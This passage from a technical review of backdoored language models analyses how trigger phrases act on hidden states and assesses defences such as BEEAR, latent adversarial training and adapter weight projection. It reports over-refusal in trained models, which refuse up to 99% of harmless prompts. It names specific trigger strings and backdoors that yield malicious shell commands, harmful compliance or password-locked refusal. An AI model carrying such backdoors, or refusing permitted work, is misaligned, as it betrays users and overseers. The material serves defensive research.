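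The claim of orthogonality has the weakest support of these results. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, many directions can separate 60 sentences perfectly, and each probe uses only one. A signal that this direction misses may still overlap with others that distinguish French from English. Kulumba and colleagues also tried to measure the angle directly, using the average difference between paired French and English sentences. These differences were consistent across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, they varied so much that the researchers say there was no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

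The safer conclusion is that a classifier that recognises ordinary French well does not classify the trigger's drift in the middle layers as French. This still fits poorly with the simplest version of the switch explanation, in which the trigger moves the hidden state in the same direction as French text. It is less informative about whether two triggers converge, because the same experiments on the German trigger gave only noise. German made up less than 1% of the training data, and Kulumba and colleagues suspect that the model's German is too weak for their methods.

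### Detecting a trigger and choosing a language

*LLM Forensics* does compare the two triggers, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions f₁, f₂ and so on, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, and most of the coefficients a are zero for any given hidden state. Each direction is called a feature, and its coefficient is the feature's activation. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text.

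They tested these features by zeroing up to ten selected ones on prompts with the trigger, and by adding the direction of one feature to prompts without a trigger. The second test adds the same vector to every prompt, so it is a search for a universal perturbation among the dictionary's directions.

The table shows the results for one SAE at layer 15 of the 8B model, with 100 prompts per test.

| | French trigger | German trigger |
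|---|---|---|
| Feature that best detects the trigger | no. 11807 | no. 11807 |
| Target language with trigger, all features kept | 82% | 92% |
| Target language with trigger, selected features set to zero | 3% | 0% |
| Target language without trigger, best single feature added | 89% | 0% |

The same feature, 11807, detected both triggers almost perfectly and was active at the end of every triggered prompt, but adding it to clean prompts never produced German. It therefore behaves like the shared part c in the example above. It seems to indicate that one of the Latin triggers is present, while something else determines the language. Feature 16568 detected the French trigger moderately well and the German one less well, so it may help determine the language.

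The researchers scaled the added vector to the feature's largest activation on prompts without a trigger, which may partly explain why it failed to induce German. For a feature that responds almost only to triggers, that value could be much smaller than its activation when a trigger is present. The table shows the best result among several features and strengths.

How much the triggers share depends on the layer and the size of the model. The paper counted features that detected a trigger with an F1 score of at least 0.8. (F1 combines the share of triggers a feature catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1.) In the 8B model, at least one feature met this standard for both triggers in 13 of the 27 comparable layers. In the 1B model, none did in any of the ten comparable layers. The larger model has evidently developed some shared mechanism for detecting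 triggers, while the smaller one either lacks such a mechanism or has one that an SAE can't separate.

After layer 31, near the output, the best detectors of the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Adding any of them made the model write French on at most 3% of clean prompts, and removing them from triggered prompts did not stop the switch to French. These features seem to reflect an output language that earlier layers have already determined.

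### One component, two directions

A trigger can use the model's ordinary components for a language without that language's ordinary signal, because one component can respond to several directions.

Take a single neuron in a late MLP that raises the scores of French tokens. Let n be the direction, of length one, along which ordinary French text moves the hidden state, and let t be the direction along which the trigger moves it, also of length one and at right angles to n. Suppose the neuron becomes active when

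(n + t) · h > 5

The neuron activates when French text moves h by 8 along n or when a trigger moves h by 8 along t. In both cases, the neuron writes the same vector, and the model then produces French. The two signals are orthogonal before the neuron, so a probe that measures only n would classify the triggered state as English.

The study of attention heads identified components with large effects in both settings, while the study of layers examined the vectors that reach those components. The same component can have a large effect in both settings even if it receives different vectors in each. One study points to heads in layers 27 and 30 and the other to the MLP in layer 31, but these findings are compatible because the first study ranks heads only against one another. A head can be among the top ten and still account for only a small part of the total effect.

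The German trigger could use a third direction and partly different neurons. Its drift would then have little in common with the French trigger's in the middle layers, even though many of the same heads and MLPs process both triggers.

### What a search at a middle layer would find

None of the three studies fitted a δ to Gaperon as BEEAR does, but the example suggests that such a search would return an equal mixture of the ordinary French signal and the trigger's. Gradient descent moves δ in the direction that raises the score of French fastest, which is n + t for the neuron above. In that direction, δ would need a length of 5/√2, or about 3.5, to activate the neuron, while a vector along n or t alone would need a length of 5. The cosine similarity between δ and the trigger's drift would be 0.71.

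Many ordinary features of a prompt probably lead a language model to write French, such as a French word, a request for a translation or a mention of Paris. If the neuron responds equally to t and to the directions for nine such features, all at right angles to each other, the fastest direction is the sum of the ten vectors. Its cosine similarity with t is 1/√10, or about 0.32. As the number of ordinary features that lead to a behaviour grows, any one trigger contributes less to δ.

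The overlap could be smaller still. Suppose the trigger has its own neuron, which is active only when t · h > 5. On clean prompts, t · h is near zero, so a small change in h along t has no effect, and the gradient in that direction is zero. A gradient search starting from δ = 0 would never find this route, however effective the route was. The activation functions in Llama-type models are smoother than this, but their slopes are also small when a neuron is far from active. The fourth explanation differs here from the third, which assumes that a trigger's drift has a component along the read-out direction at a clean prompt.

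*LLM Forensics* includes an experiment close to a blind search of this kind. The researchers trained some SAEs on text with every trigger removed. At layer 15 of the 8B model, adding a single feature from these SAEs made the model write French on 91% of clean prompts, and adding another made it write German on 93%. So a universal perturbation for German does exist at this layer, and one can find it without knowing the trigger.

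The German trigger may not use this direction, however. When the researchers passed triggered prompts through the same SAEs, which keep only what their dictionaries can represent, the model wrote French in 16% of cases and never wrote German. The SAEs lost most of what the triggers contributed, and the paper concludes that such SAEs learn ways to control the output language but miss the route from the trigger to the behaviour.

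This is the clearest sign so far that a working perturbation and a trigger can differ, but the loss may have had more to do with the SAE's imperfect reproduction of hidden states than with separate paths. Some SAEs trained on text *with* triggers also lost the triggers' effect. In four such tests at the same layer, triggered prompts gave the target language in only 0% to 33% of cases. Measuring the cosine similarity between the feature that produces German and the German trigger's drift would be a more direct test.

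If the two do differ, a defence that trains the model to ignore δ could fail in two ways. It could leave the trigger intact, since the training never involved the trigger's route. Or it could disable the neuron altogether, which would stop the trigger but also harm the model's ordinary French. BEEAR's success against harmful-compliance triggers makes the first outcome unlikely for those backdoors. But the second outcome would have counted as a success there, because the defender wants the model to refuse harmful requests with or without a trigger.

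### When the triggers themselves should not converge

Convergence is least likely when triggers have different target behaviours. The near-zero similarities between French and German outputs in the shared attention head fit this, although they come from a late layer. Bouger and colleagues also found that backdoors that output a fixed sentence mostly kept working after retraining had removed other kinds of backdoor. But in Gaperon-8B, removing either language trigger also removed the other.

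Different trigger words with the *same* target are a much weaker reason to expect separate paths. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained one model with three triggers, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", which all caused the same kind of misclassification. Each trigger worked about as well as it did when it was the only one in the model, within roughly two percentage points. They infer that the triggers occupy distinct regions of the model's internal space that do not conflict.

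They did not measure hidden states in this experiment, however, and the success rates cannot show whether the triggers share a path. Triggers that all lead to the same wrong label would not be expected to interfere with one another, even if their drifts are identical. Another of their results suggests that some triggers do share a path. In a model trained only on "James Bond", the word "James" alone succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 20% for an unrelated phrase. When the training included other triggers with similar word vectors, such as "Jim Bar", the rate for "James" rose to 71%. Adding less similar triggers made little or no difference. The model seems to have learned something common to a group of similar names.

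A single trigger can raise the same problem as several if its content selects the output. For example, a backdoor might respond to "code word" followed by a city by recommending a hotel in that city. The part of the drift that represents the city has to differ between Lima and Oslo, or the model could not name the right place. If the backdoor accepts 100 cities, a constant δ can reproduce the correct recommendation for at most one of them, though it might still reproduce what they have in common, such as the decision to recommend a hotel. The year in the insecure-code backdoor doesn't create this problem because only one of its two values changes the model's behaviour, so a single δ is enough to represent it.

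None of these Gaperon studies tested a trigger like this, but the two language triggers come close. Each consists of three Latin words, and one could think of them as two settings of a single backdoor. In the larger model, they share a feature that detects them but differ in whatever selects the language, as one would expect from a trigger with variable content.

### Behaviours without a switch

Triggers for the same behaviour may also stay separate if the model has no existing mechanism for producing it. For example, if an attacker teaches two copies of a model to answer a trigger with the same meaningless string of characters, small differences in the data or training order could lead the copies to learn different directions.

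Direct evidence for this condition is scarce. Even German, which the model had seen little of, had a switch. No feature from the trigger-trained SAEs produced much German, but the SAEs trained without triggers found one that produced it reliably. The German trigger also shared slightly more heads with ordinary language than the French one did. A better test would be to plant a meaningless target behaviour in two copies of one model and compare the drifts.

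### Drifts that depend on the prompt

One trigger may have no constant drift even when it has only one target behaviour. Take a model that judges film reviews, with a score s that is positive for a favourable verdict and negative for an unfavourable one. Suppose the trigger reverses the verdict. A review with a score of 4 has to move to −4, a change of −8. A review with a score of −3 has to move to 3, a change of +6. In general the required change is

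−2 s(x)

which differs in size and sign from one review to the next. A constant δ that pushes hard towards the unfavourable verdict gives the trigger's answer for reviews the model would have judged favourably, and the wrong answer for the rest. With equal numbers of each, it would match the trigger half the time.

Even so, a constant δ could work earlier in the network. The trigger might first add the same "reverse the verdict" signal to every review, and later layers could then combine it with the score to compute the reversal. A δ that copied this signal would work at an early layer but fail after the reversal. The drift a trigger causes can therefore be uniform at one depth and depend on the prompt at another, even though both lead to the same behaviour.

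The variation at layer 17 in Gaperon-8B may be a small case of this. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some heads there respond strongly on only some prompts. But a layer's share of the trigger's effect is different from its drift, and they do not report how much the drifts of individual prompts vary around their mean.

### Layers before the model recognises the trigger

Convergence should also fail at layers where the final position has not yet received the trigger's information. If the trigger is at the front of a prompt, the vector entering the first layer at the final position is the same with or without it, apart from any effect of the changed position, so the drift there is zero or close to it. If the trigger is at the end, the final position holds the trigger's last token, and the drift at first mostly reflects that token rather than the whole phrase. Two triggers with different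 last tokens would then have quite different drifts, even if they have the same target behaviour.

In Gaperon-8B, this stage is over by about layer 7. The German trigger in the 1B model is unusually late. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the trigger's information first forms at a token in the middle of the phrase and moves to the final position only around layer 12 of 16. So a defender can't pick one depth for all triggers and assume that their information has reached the end of the prompt.

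A δ might still work at a layer this early. Gradient descent could find a vector that later layers turn into the target behaviour, even if no trigger has yet changed the hidden state at that position. The δ would then have to work because of how later layers respond to it, since the triggers would have caused no common drift for it to copy.

### When the defender is looking for the wrong behaviour

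Even if the triggers converge, the search for δ may miss them. BEEAR searches for a δ that produces a behaviour the defender specifies, so δ can resemble the trigger's drift only if that behaviour is close to the attacker's. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation and give the example of an attacker who wants the model to output particular web addresses, while the defender looks for compliance with harmful requests in general.

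Suppose such a backdoor adds an attacker's link to recipes and travel advice. The model already answers these requests, so the trigger has no refusal to overcome. The defender's search uses requests for explosives or malware and looks for a δ that makes "Sure" more likely than a refusal. This search does not favour the direction that adds the link. The defender could find a δ that works on every harmful request, train the model to resist it completely, and leave the link backdoor unchanged.

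The experiments do not show how large the mismatch can become before the method fails. In all eight models, the defender's examples were close to the attacker's aim, using either the word "Sure" in place of a refusal or samples of the attacker's own insecure code. A useful experiment would keep one backdoor fixed and make the defender's examples gradually less similar to it, starting with the attacker's own vulnerabilities, then using other insecure code, and then harmful answers without code.

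Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured the models' usefulness only with MT-Bench, which mainly assesses style and may miss changes in reasoning or other abilities. This matters more if δ acts through the model's ordinary routes to a behaviour, because training the model to ignore δ could then weaken abilities that use the same routes. In a language-switching model, the loss might appear only in French text, which a test in English would not reveal.

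Finally, an attacker could try to build backdoors that lack a common signature. Zeng and colleagues raise this possibility but are unsure whether such backdoors would work reliably.

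## What experiments on layer choice and perturbation size show

If the drifts from different triggers merge at some depth, a universal perturbation should begin to work there. Trying perturbations of several sizes at every layer might therefore show where that depth is. Researchers have run several such experiments, but most measured how a model behaves after training against the perturbation, and that behavior depends on much more than whether the perturbation resembles a trigger's drift.

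### BEEAR at every layer

Zeng and colleagues did their main runs of BEEAR at layer 9, but they also ran it separately at each of layers 1 to 31 in all eight models. For each layer, they recorded the first of 15 epochs (rounds of searching for δ and retraining) at which the trigger's attack success rate fell below 25%. They counted a layer as a failure if the rate never fell that low, though more epochs might have helped. The best layers varied by model, but layers 9 to 12 were the most reliable.

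The better results at layer 9 fit the convergence hypothesis quite well. In Gaperon-8B, which also has 32 layers, the French trigger's information reaches the final position by about layer 7, shortly before layer 9. Convergence can also explain why later layers work less well, because a drift that is uniform at layer 9 may depend on the prompt by layer 25, and a constant δ could then no longer reproduce it.

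However, the sweep measures how quickly retraining removes a backdoor, which also depends on several other things. A δ added after layer 28 passes through only four more layers, so retraining can change only how those four respond to it. A δ added after layer 9 passes through 23 more layers. This difference alone could make removal slower at late layers.

A late δ also has little influence on most of the reply. The model computes the first word at the last position of the prompt, where δ acts directly. It computes later words at new positions, which δ can affect only through attention in later layers. A δ added after layer 31 has only one such layer left, so it might change the first word to "Sure" and do little else, in which case learning to resist it would not teach the model much about the rest of its answer.

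Adding a δ after layer 1 is similar to replacing the last few tokens of the prompt. Training against token suffixes gave little protection from triggers at the front, so perturbing the earliest layers might fail for front triggers in particular. Zeng and colleagues do not discuss whether the best layers depended on the trigger's position.

The criterion also ignores other changes to the model, so a model that refused everything would meet it. In a separate experiment on one model, Zeng and colleagues found that helpfulness collapsed during backdoor removal without the ordinary conversations, and that the model needed about 50 of them to stay helpful. Some layers in the sweep could have reached the threshold sooner because retraining there did more damage to the model.

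Seven of the eight models descend from Llama-2-7b, so their agreement on layers 9 to 12 may partly reflect how computation is distributed across that model's layers.

### How large δ can become

Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of token positions δ covers, which they call its length. With δ at layer 9, any fixed number of positions from five to nine worked in all eight models. The triggers had between two and 60 tokens, so δ evidently does not need as many positions as the trigger has tokens. We would expect this if the trigger's information has reached the end of the prompt by layer 9, but also if δ suppressed refusal without imitating any trigger.

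The experiment does not isolate the effect of size. Covering nine positions instead of five increases the number of values the search can adjust from 20,480 to 36,864. If δ has the same L2 length at each position, its total L2 length also grows by a factor of √(9/5), or about 1.34.

BEEAR's search has no norm budget and simply takes K gradient steps from zero, with K "sufficiently large" for δ to converge. As the loss can keep falling, δ's final size may depend on when the search stops. With a step size η and gradients g₁ to g_K, the result is

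δ = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

so its length is at most η × K × (the longest gradient). The number of steps therefore acts as a hidden norm budget, and because gradients differ between layers, so does the budget.

For example, suppose hidden states are five times as long at layer 28 as at layer 9, and later layers respond equally to equal *relative* changes. A change of a given length then has a fifth of the effect at layer 28, so the gradients there are a fifth as long. While the gradients stay roughly constant, the same number of steps produces a δ a fifth as long, which is 25 times smaller relative to the hidden states. BEEAR could then fail at layer 28 because the search stopped too soon. Zeng and colleagues do not mention adjusting the step size or number of steps for each layer.

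### Latent adversarial training

A related method sets an explicit budget. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, train models to behave well while perturbations act on their hidden states. BEEAR does this too, but they compute a separate perturbation for every prompt. For one prompt xᵢ and one layer, the search is

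δᵢ = the δ that minimises L( F(xᵢ, δ), bad answerᵢ ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε

L and F mean the same as for BEEAR, and ε is the maximum norm of δ. The method, projected gradient descent, takes ordinary gradient steps and scales δ back to length ε whenever it gets longer. The perturbation can be applied to all prompt tokens, not only the last five, but not to the reply.

Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results by perturbing several layers at once. For backdoors they used layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, each with its own L2 bound. They tested five chat models that Rando and colleagues had poisoned through human feedback for a 2024 competition. They assumed the defender did not know the trigger and had only a vague idea of the unwanted behaviour, so they took their examples of harmful answers from a public dataset rather than from the triggered models.

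The experiment compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) alone with DPO combined with perturbations. DPO trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. In the first condition, it taught the models to prefer harmless answers. In the second, perturbations first pushed the models towards the harmful answer, and DPO then trained them to prefer the harmless one anyway. A separate reward model gave safer replies higher scores. The table shows average scores for four of the five backdoors.

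| Trigger | Before, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and latent training, with trigger | After DPO and latent training, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

DPO alone left all four triggers working to some extent. With latent training, three of the models gave safer answers with the trigger than they had originally given without it, when they scored 1.3 to 2.2. The fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", was the most resistant to DPO, with a score of −12.7 afterward. In another condition, Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the models approximate reconstructions of the triggers, found by a competition team. DPO alone still left the "CalatheaOrnata" score at −12.7, but adding latent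 training raised it to 2.4.

Without the reconstructions, latent training had only a small side effect, lowering scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points compared with DPO alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the method as very successful at removing the backdoor in every case. The last two columns suggest some of the effect remained, because the trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points in three models and by 3.9 points in the "ILoveAppleJuice" model.

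BEEAR's two models with poisoned feedback are also among these five, so we can roughly compare universal and per-prompt perturbations. After BEEAR, the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model scored 2.75 with the trigger and 2.78 without it, a gap of 0.03, compared with 1.5 after latent adversarial training. For "CalatheaOrnata", the gap was 0.08 after BEEAR. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal perturbations might better target the main mechanisms behind an unwanted output, which could explain the smaller gap. But the two groups used different test prompts, training data and losses, and BEEAR's search had no norm limit, so any of these differences could also explain it.

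### What per-prompt perturbations imply about a common direction

Latent adversarial training uses a separate perturbation for each prompt, so it could remove a backdoor even if no single direction worked on all prompts. Removing a backdoor by training on perturbed hidden states is therefore not evidence of a uniform drift. BEEAR's success shows only that training with a universal perturbation can also remove backdoors.

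The per-prompt perturbations might still have a common direction. If every prompt has a similar read-out direction, separate searches will find similar vectors. This is easy to check by averaging them. For N perturbations of length ε with an average pairwise cosine similarity of c, the length of the average is

ε √( 1/N + c (N − 1)/N )

The average of 100 unrelated perturbations, each of length ε, would have length 0.1 ε. If the perturbations instead had an average pairwise cosine similarity c of only 0.09, their average would have length 0.31 ε, about three times as long. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report this kind of comparison, and they leave the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour to future work.

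Perturbations may not even have to produce the target behaviour. In *untargeted* latent adversarial training, the search pushes the model away from the good answer without favouring any particular bad one:

δᵢ = the δ that maximises L( F(xᵢ, δ), good answerᵢ ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε

According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Casper and colleagues (2024) used untargeted perturbations to defend against backdoors and unforeseen kinds of adversarial attack. BEEAR's loss combines both aims.

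If a δ that merely disrupts good behaviour can help remove a backdoor, δ need not imitate the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues' results with randomly chosen labels in image classifiers also suggest this. But the choice of aim can still matter. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted training as defences against jailbreaks in Llama3-8B, untargeted training was about as good or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against one that writes the start of the model's reply and one that uses gradients to search for a suffix.

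These experiments don't show how large a perturbation has to be, because Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of bounds but the table gives results only for the ones they chose. They also perturbed four layers at once, so the results don't show whether layer 12 mattered more than layer 28.

### Middle layers also work best without a backdoor

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, varied both the layer and the bound, but for general safety training rather than backdoor removal. They trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements describing undesirable traits, such as "I insult people", while perturbations pushed it towards agreeing. The training data contained no harmful requests, but the trained model refused nearly all the harmful requests in a standard test, including those that used any of five kinds of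 jailbreak.

When Merzouk and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time, the perturbations at layers 8 to 16 reduced the success of harmful requests most. Perturbing the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) or the final layers was much less effective. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, layers 8 to 16 are 22% to 44% of the way through. BEEAR's layers 9 to 12 fall within that range, at 28% to 38% of the way through a 32-layer model.

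This similarity weakens BEEAR's sweep as evidence of convergence. Nobody had planted a trigger in Qwen3-8B, so merging trigger drifts cannot explain why its middle layers worked best. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that hidden states at this depth represent more than individual words but do not yet determine the output. The same explanation could account for BEEAR's result. But two sweeps can give similar results for different reasons, and the Qwen3 sweep used a separate, bounded perturbation for each prompt.

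The success rate of harmful requests fell as the perturbation bound ε increased, but raising ε beyond 1 brought much smaller reductions. The main experiments used ε = 6, well into the range where further increases had little effect.

The effect may flatten because a perturbation of length 1 already overcomes most prompts' margins, so a longer one gives the model little more to learn from. Alternatively, the search may never have reached the larger bounds. It took 16 gradient steps per batch, so with a step length of 0.05, for example, it could move at most 0.8 from its starting point, and a bound of 6 would have no more effect than a bound of 1. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing the lengths the perturbations reached.

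A drop in the success rate of harmful requests after training is weak evidence that the perturbations represented anything in particular. Merzouk and colleagues tried variants in which they reversed the correct answers, shuffled them at random or used traits unrelated to safety. All of these could eventually make harmful requests fail too, although the models lost much of their general ability.

They also tested 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, and their trained model refused 66%. A model with standard targeted latent adversarial training, which was about as resistant to harmful requests, refused 99%. Some apparently successful removal in experiments of this kind could likewise be a general increase in refusals.

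### Removing a backdoor from the weights

An experiment on model weights points to late layers instead. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a model. The adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, to each weight matrix. In the main test, a Qwen2.5-0.5B model with a poisoned adapter wrote a malicious shell command when given a phrase resembling a code comment.

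Their defence compares what the adapter adds at each module with and without a suffix on the prompt. It finds the main direction u of the difference, a vector of length one, and removes it from B:

B′ = B − u (uᵀB)

Across 240 test prompts with various suffixes, this reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0%.

Fu and Gao then applied the projection only to the MLPs, which reduced the success rate to 0%, and only to attention, which left it at 46.2%. This suggests that the backdoor is in the MLPs, but the projection also changed the MLPs much more. It reduced the norm of the adapter's combined B weights by 16.2% when applied to the MLPs, compared with 2.3% for attention. Since the removed component is at right angles to what remains, Pythagoras's theorem puts the changes themselves at about 55% and 21% of the original norm.

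They therefore repeated the comparison with every change the same size as the attention-only one. This weakened the projection for the larger groups.

| Where they changed the weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.4% |
| Late layers (16 to 23) | 12.5% |
| All layers | 19.6% |
| MLPs only | 30.4% |
| Attention only | 46.2% |
| Middle layers (8 to 15) | 66.7% |
| Early layers (0 to 7) | 70.8% |

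When the changes to MLPs and attention were the same size, the MLPs' lead shrank from 46 points to 16. Much of the original lead therefore came from the size of the change rather than its location. Changing only the late layers also worked better than spreading a change of the same size over the whole model. BEEAR's layer sweep does not correct for the size of the change.

The high figures for early and middle layers need careful interpretation because they exceed the rate with no change. In these cases, Fu and Gao found that the model also wrote the malicious command more often on prompts without a trigger, up from 8.3% to as much as 66.7% of the time. They attribute this to damage to normal instruction following. The poor result for middle layers may therefore reflect this damage more than a backdoor that bypasses those layers.

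Size also mattered in another of their tests, which used one direction for all modules with outputs of the same dimension. This shared direction had little similarity to the modules' own directions (average cosine similarities were 0.08 to 0.14) and reduced the success rate to 24.2%. When they matched the size of the change to that of the module-by-module method, the same direction reduced the rate to 9.6%, so how effective a direction looks may depend on the size at which it is tested.

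The backdoor could remain even when the attack success rate was low after these edits. Fu and Gao merged a cleaned adapter into the model, then trained the merged model on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, the attack again succeeded every time, while the same training had no effect on a model that had never had the backdoor. The 25% threshold in BEEAR's sweep could not detect such a remnant.

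### Why weights and hidden states can give different answers

BEEAR works best from layer 9 to layer 12 and the weight edits work best in the last third of the network, but the two sweeps measure different things. A weight edit removes part of what the attacker's training added, so it works best where removing a given amount does most to stop the malicious output. BEEAR adds a vector that need not resemble anything the attacker put there, and its sweep shows where training against such a vector helps most. Both results could hold in a model like Gaperon-8B, where the trigger's signal is present throughout the middle layers but the last MLP does most to turn it into French words.

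The units also differ. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change to one weight matrix that gives a network a chosen output. They do this for simple feedforward networks whose later layers are locally invertible, so that one can work backwards from the output to the required hidden state. If the matrix receives a vector z and its output has to shift by Δh, the smallest change is

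ΔW = Δh zᵀ / |z|²

for a single input, and its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is

|ΔW| = |Δh| / |z|

The same hidden-state shift requires a smaller weight change where the incoming vector z is longer. Suppose a shift of length 10 would set off a behaviour at an early layer, where |z| is 20, and a shift of length 20 would do so at a late layer, where |z| is 100. The early layer needs half the hidden-state shift, but the late layer needs a smaller weight change (20/100 = 0.2, compared with 10/20 = 0.5), so which layer is more sensitive depends on which of the two is measured.

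For many inputs, the required weight change also depends on how the incoming vectors vary, because one matrix has to produce the right shift for each of them. So no fixed factor converts a limit on the size of weight changes into a limit on the size of hidden-state changes.

### Why one bound means different things at different layers

Layers are hard to compare even within hidden-state experiments. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so hidden states generally get longer with depth. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the hidden state, the hidden state's length would be √4 = 2 after layer 4 and √28 ≈ 5.3 after layer 28. A perturbation of length 1 would then be half as long as the hidden state at layer 4 but less than a fifth as long at layer 28. Hidden states would grow faster if the layers' outputs partly aligned. Because Llama models rescale hidden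 states, a perturbation's size relative to the hidden state usually matters more than its absolute size.

An early perturbation also passes through more layers, which can strengthen or weaken it. If each layer enlarged its effect by 10%, the effect of a perturbation after layer 9 would grow to about nine times its original size by layer 32, and that of one after layer 28 to about 1.5 times. Sheshadri and colleagues had a similar problem when training a model to forget hazardous knowledge by changing its hidden states at a chosen layer. They had to set a smaller bound on perturbations two layers before the chosen one, because larger ones prevented the model from forgetting.

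Both effects make a fixed bound less restrictive at early layers. A δ that is too small is therefore unlikely to explain BEEAR's poor results at the earliest layers, but it could explain the poor results at late layers.

The number of positions also matters, because a bound on δ as a whole is different from a bound at each position. A perturbation with length 1 at each of 100 positions has a total length of 10. To meet a bound of 1 on the total length, it would have to shrink tenfold or be concentrated on a few positions.

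Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that a simple L2 bound ignores the natural spread of hidden states, which vary more along some directions than others. Suppose hidden states have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A perturbation of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first direction and ten along the second. Both perturbations satisfy the same bound, but ordinary inputs would hardly ever cause the second. A small δ can therefore put the model in a state that no trigger would produce.

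Some experiments on forgetting measured perturbations relative to the spread of hidden states. The models forgot less but kept more of their general ability. The same experiments also introduced small adapters, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

### A direct test

None of these studies measured the shortest universal perturbation that works at each layer. Measuring it would be a much better way to look for convergence, because it requires no retraining and compares perturbations with the trigger itself.

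At a given layer, researchers would use one set of prompts to search for a perturbation δ of length at most ε, then test it on others. They would judge the whole reply, not just its first word. If δ produced the target behaviour at least as often as the real trigger, they would lower ε; otherwise, they would raise it. Each round would halve the range being searched, so six rounds would narrow it to a sixty-fourth of its starting width. Gradient descent may miss shorter solutions, so the result would be an upper limit on the shortest length that works.

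They would then measure the mean drift d at the same layer and positions and report the cosine similarity between δ and d, along with two ratios:

relative size = |δ| / (average length of the hidden states)

size compared with the trigger = |δ| / |d|

The cosine could be low even if triggers do converge, because a tight budget favours the read-out direction over the drift. So one would also need to find the smallest multiple of the average drift d that works on held-out prompts. If adding d itself is enough at layer 9 but no multiple of it works at layer 3, something close to a common drift has formed between those layers. If no multiple of d works at any layer where a universal δ does, δ must be doing something that the average drift does not.

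Running the same search on the model before poisoning would be an important control. If δ has a similar length and direction in both models at every layer, the backdoor contributes nothing to it. If δ is much shorter after poisoning, but only from a certain layer onwards, the training has created a shortcut to the backdoor behavior that starts around that layer. Iwahana and colleagues found a similar shortening just before the last layer of image classifiers.

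The experiment would not take much compute. A complete BEEAR run, which includes several searches and rounds of retraining, took Zeng and colleagues about 0.1 hours on their hardware. Even if each search took that long, testing six bounds at each of 31 layers would take less than 19 hours per model.

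## Whether one direction carries over to other triggers, behaviours and models

If two triggers cause the same drift in the hidden state, a direction computed from one backdoor should also work on the other. Researchers can test this by taking a direction from one model and using it to induce and suppress the backdoor behaviour in a second model with a different backdoor. Neither test involves retraining, so the results are easier to interpret than those of defences such as BEEAR, which retrain the model.

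Mahmoud and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. They used separately trained models, so their results bear on the strongest version of the claim that one perturbation can stand in for many triggers. In the main experiments, every model started as Qwen3-8B, so a direction found in one model can be applied to another without translation.

### Five features from three backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues gave each of seven copies of Qwen3-8B a different backdoor. When triggered, one model complied with harmful requests, one refused harmless requests, one wrote "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one gave unsafe advice if the prompt named a certain country. Two mislabelled the sentiment of a text. The last was password-locked and refused everything unless the prompt contained the password. They installed one of the two sentiment backdoors by editing the weights directly, and the other six backdoors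 by fine-tuning LoRA adapters.

They then looked for sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features that these backdoors have in common, in a dictionary of about 65,000 directions. For each backdoor, they ran 100 triggered prompts through both the backdoored model and the original one, and computed the average change in each feature's activation aᵢ:

Δᵢ = mean of [ aᵢ in the backdoored model − aᵢ in the original model ]

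They listed the ten features that changed most for each of three source backdoors: harmful compliance, the password lock and the "watching" sentence. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists, compared with about 0.005 expected if the lists were random.

Exceeding chance is only weak evidence, though. Δ compares two models on the same prompt, whereas a trigger drift compares two prompts in the same model, so a feature that fine-tuning changed on every prompt, with or without a trigger, would also get a large Δ. Two of the source backdoors, the password lock and the "watching" sentence, used training data from the same collection of instructions, and Mahmoud and colleagues chose the features for both using questions from the same set of maths problems. They report no comparison with a model fine-tuned on similar data without a trigger, so it is unclear how many of the five features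 are related to backdoors. The choice of dictionary may matter too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability across training runs among the known problems of SAEs.

### Adding and subtracting the features

The features' effect on backdoors that were not used to choose them shows whether they generalise. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each feature's direction on triggered prompts and added it on clean ones. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage reduction in the trigger's success rate (suppression), and the second is the percentage of clean prompts on which the target behaviour appeared (induction). The first three rows are the source backdoors.

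| Backdoor | 3459 | 25828 | 33881 | 40485 | 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
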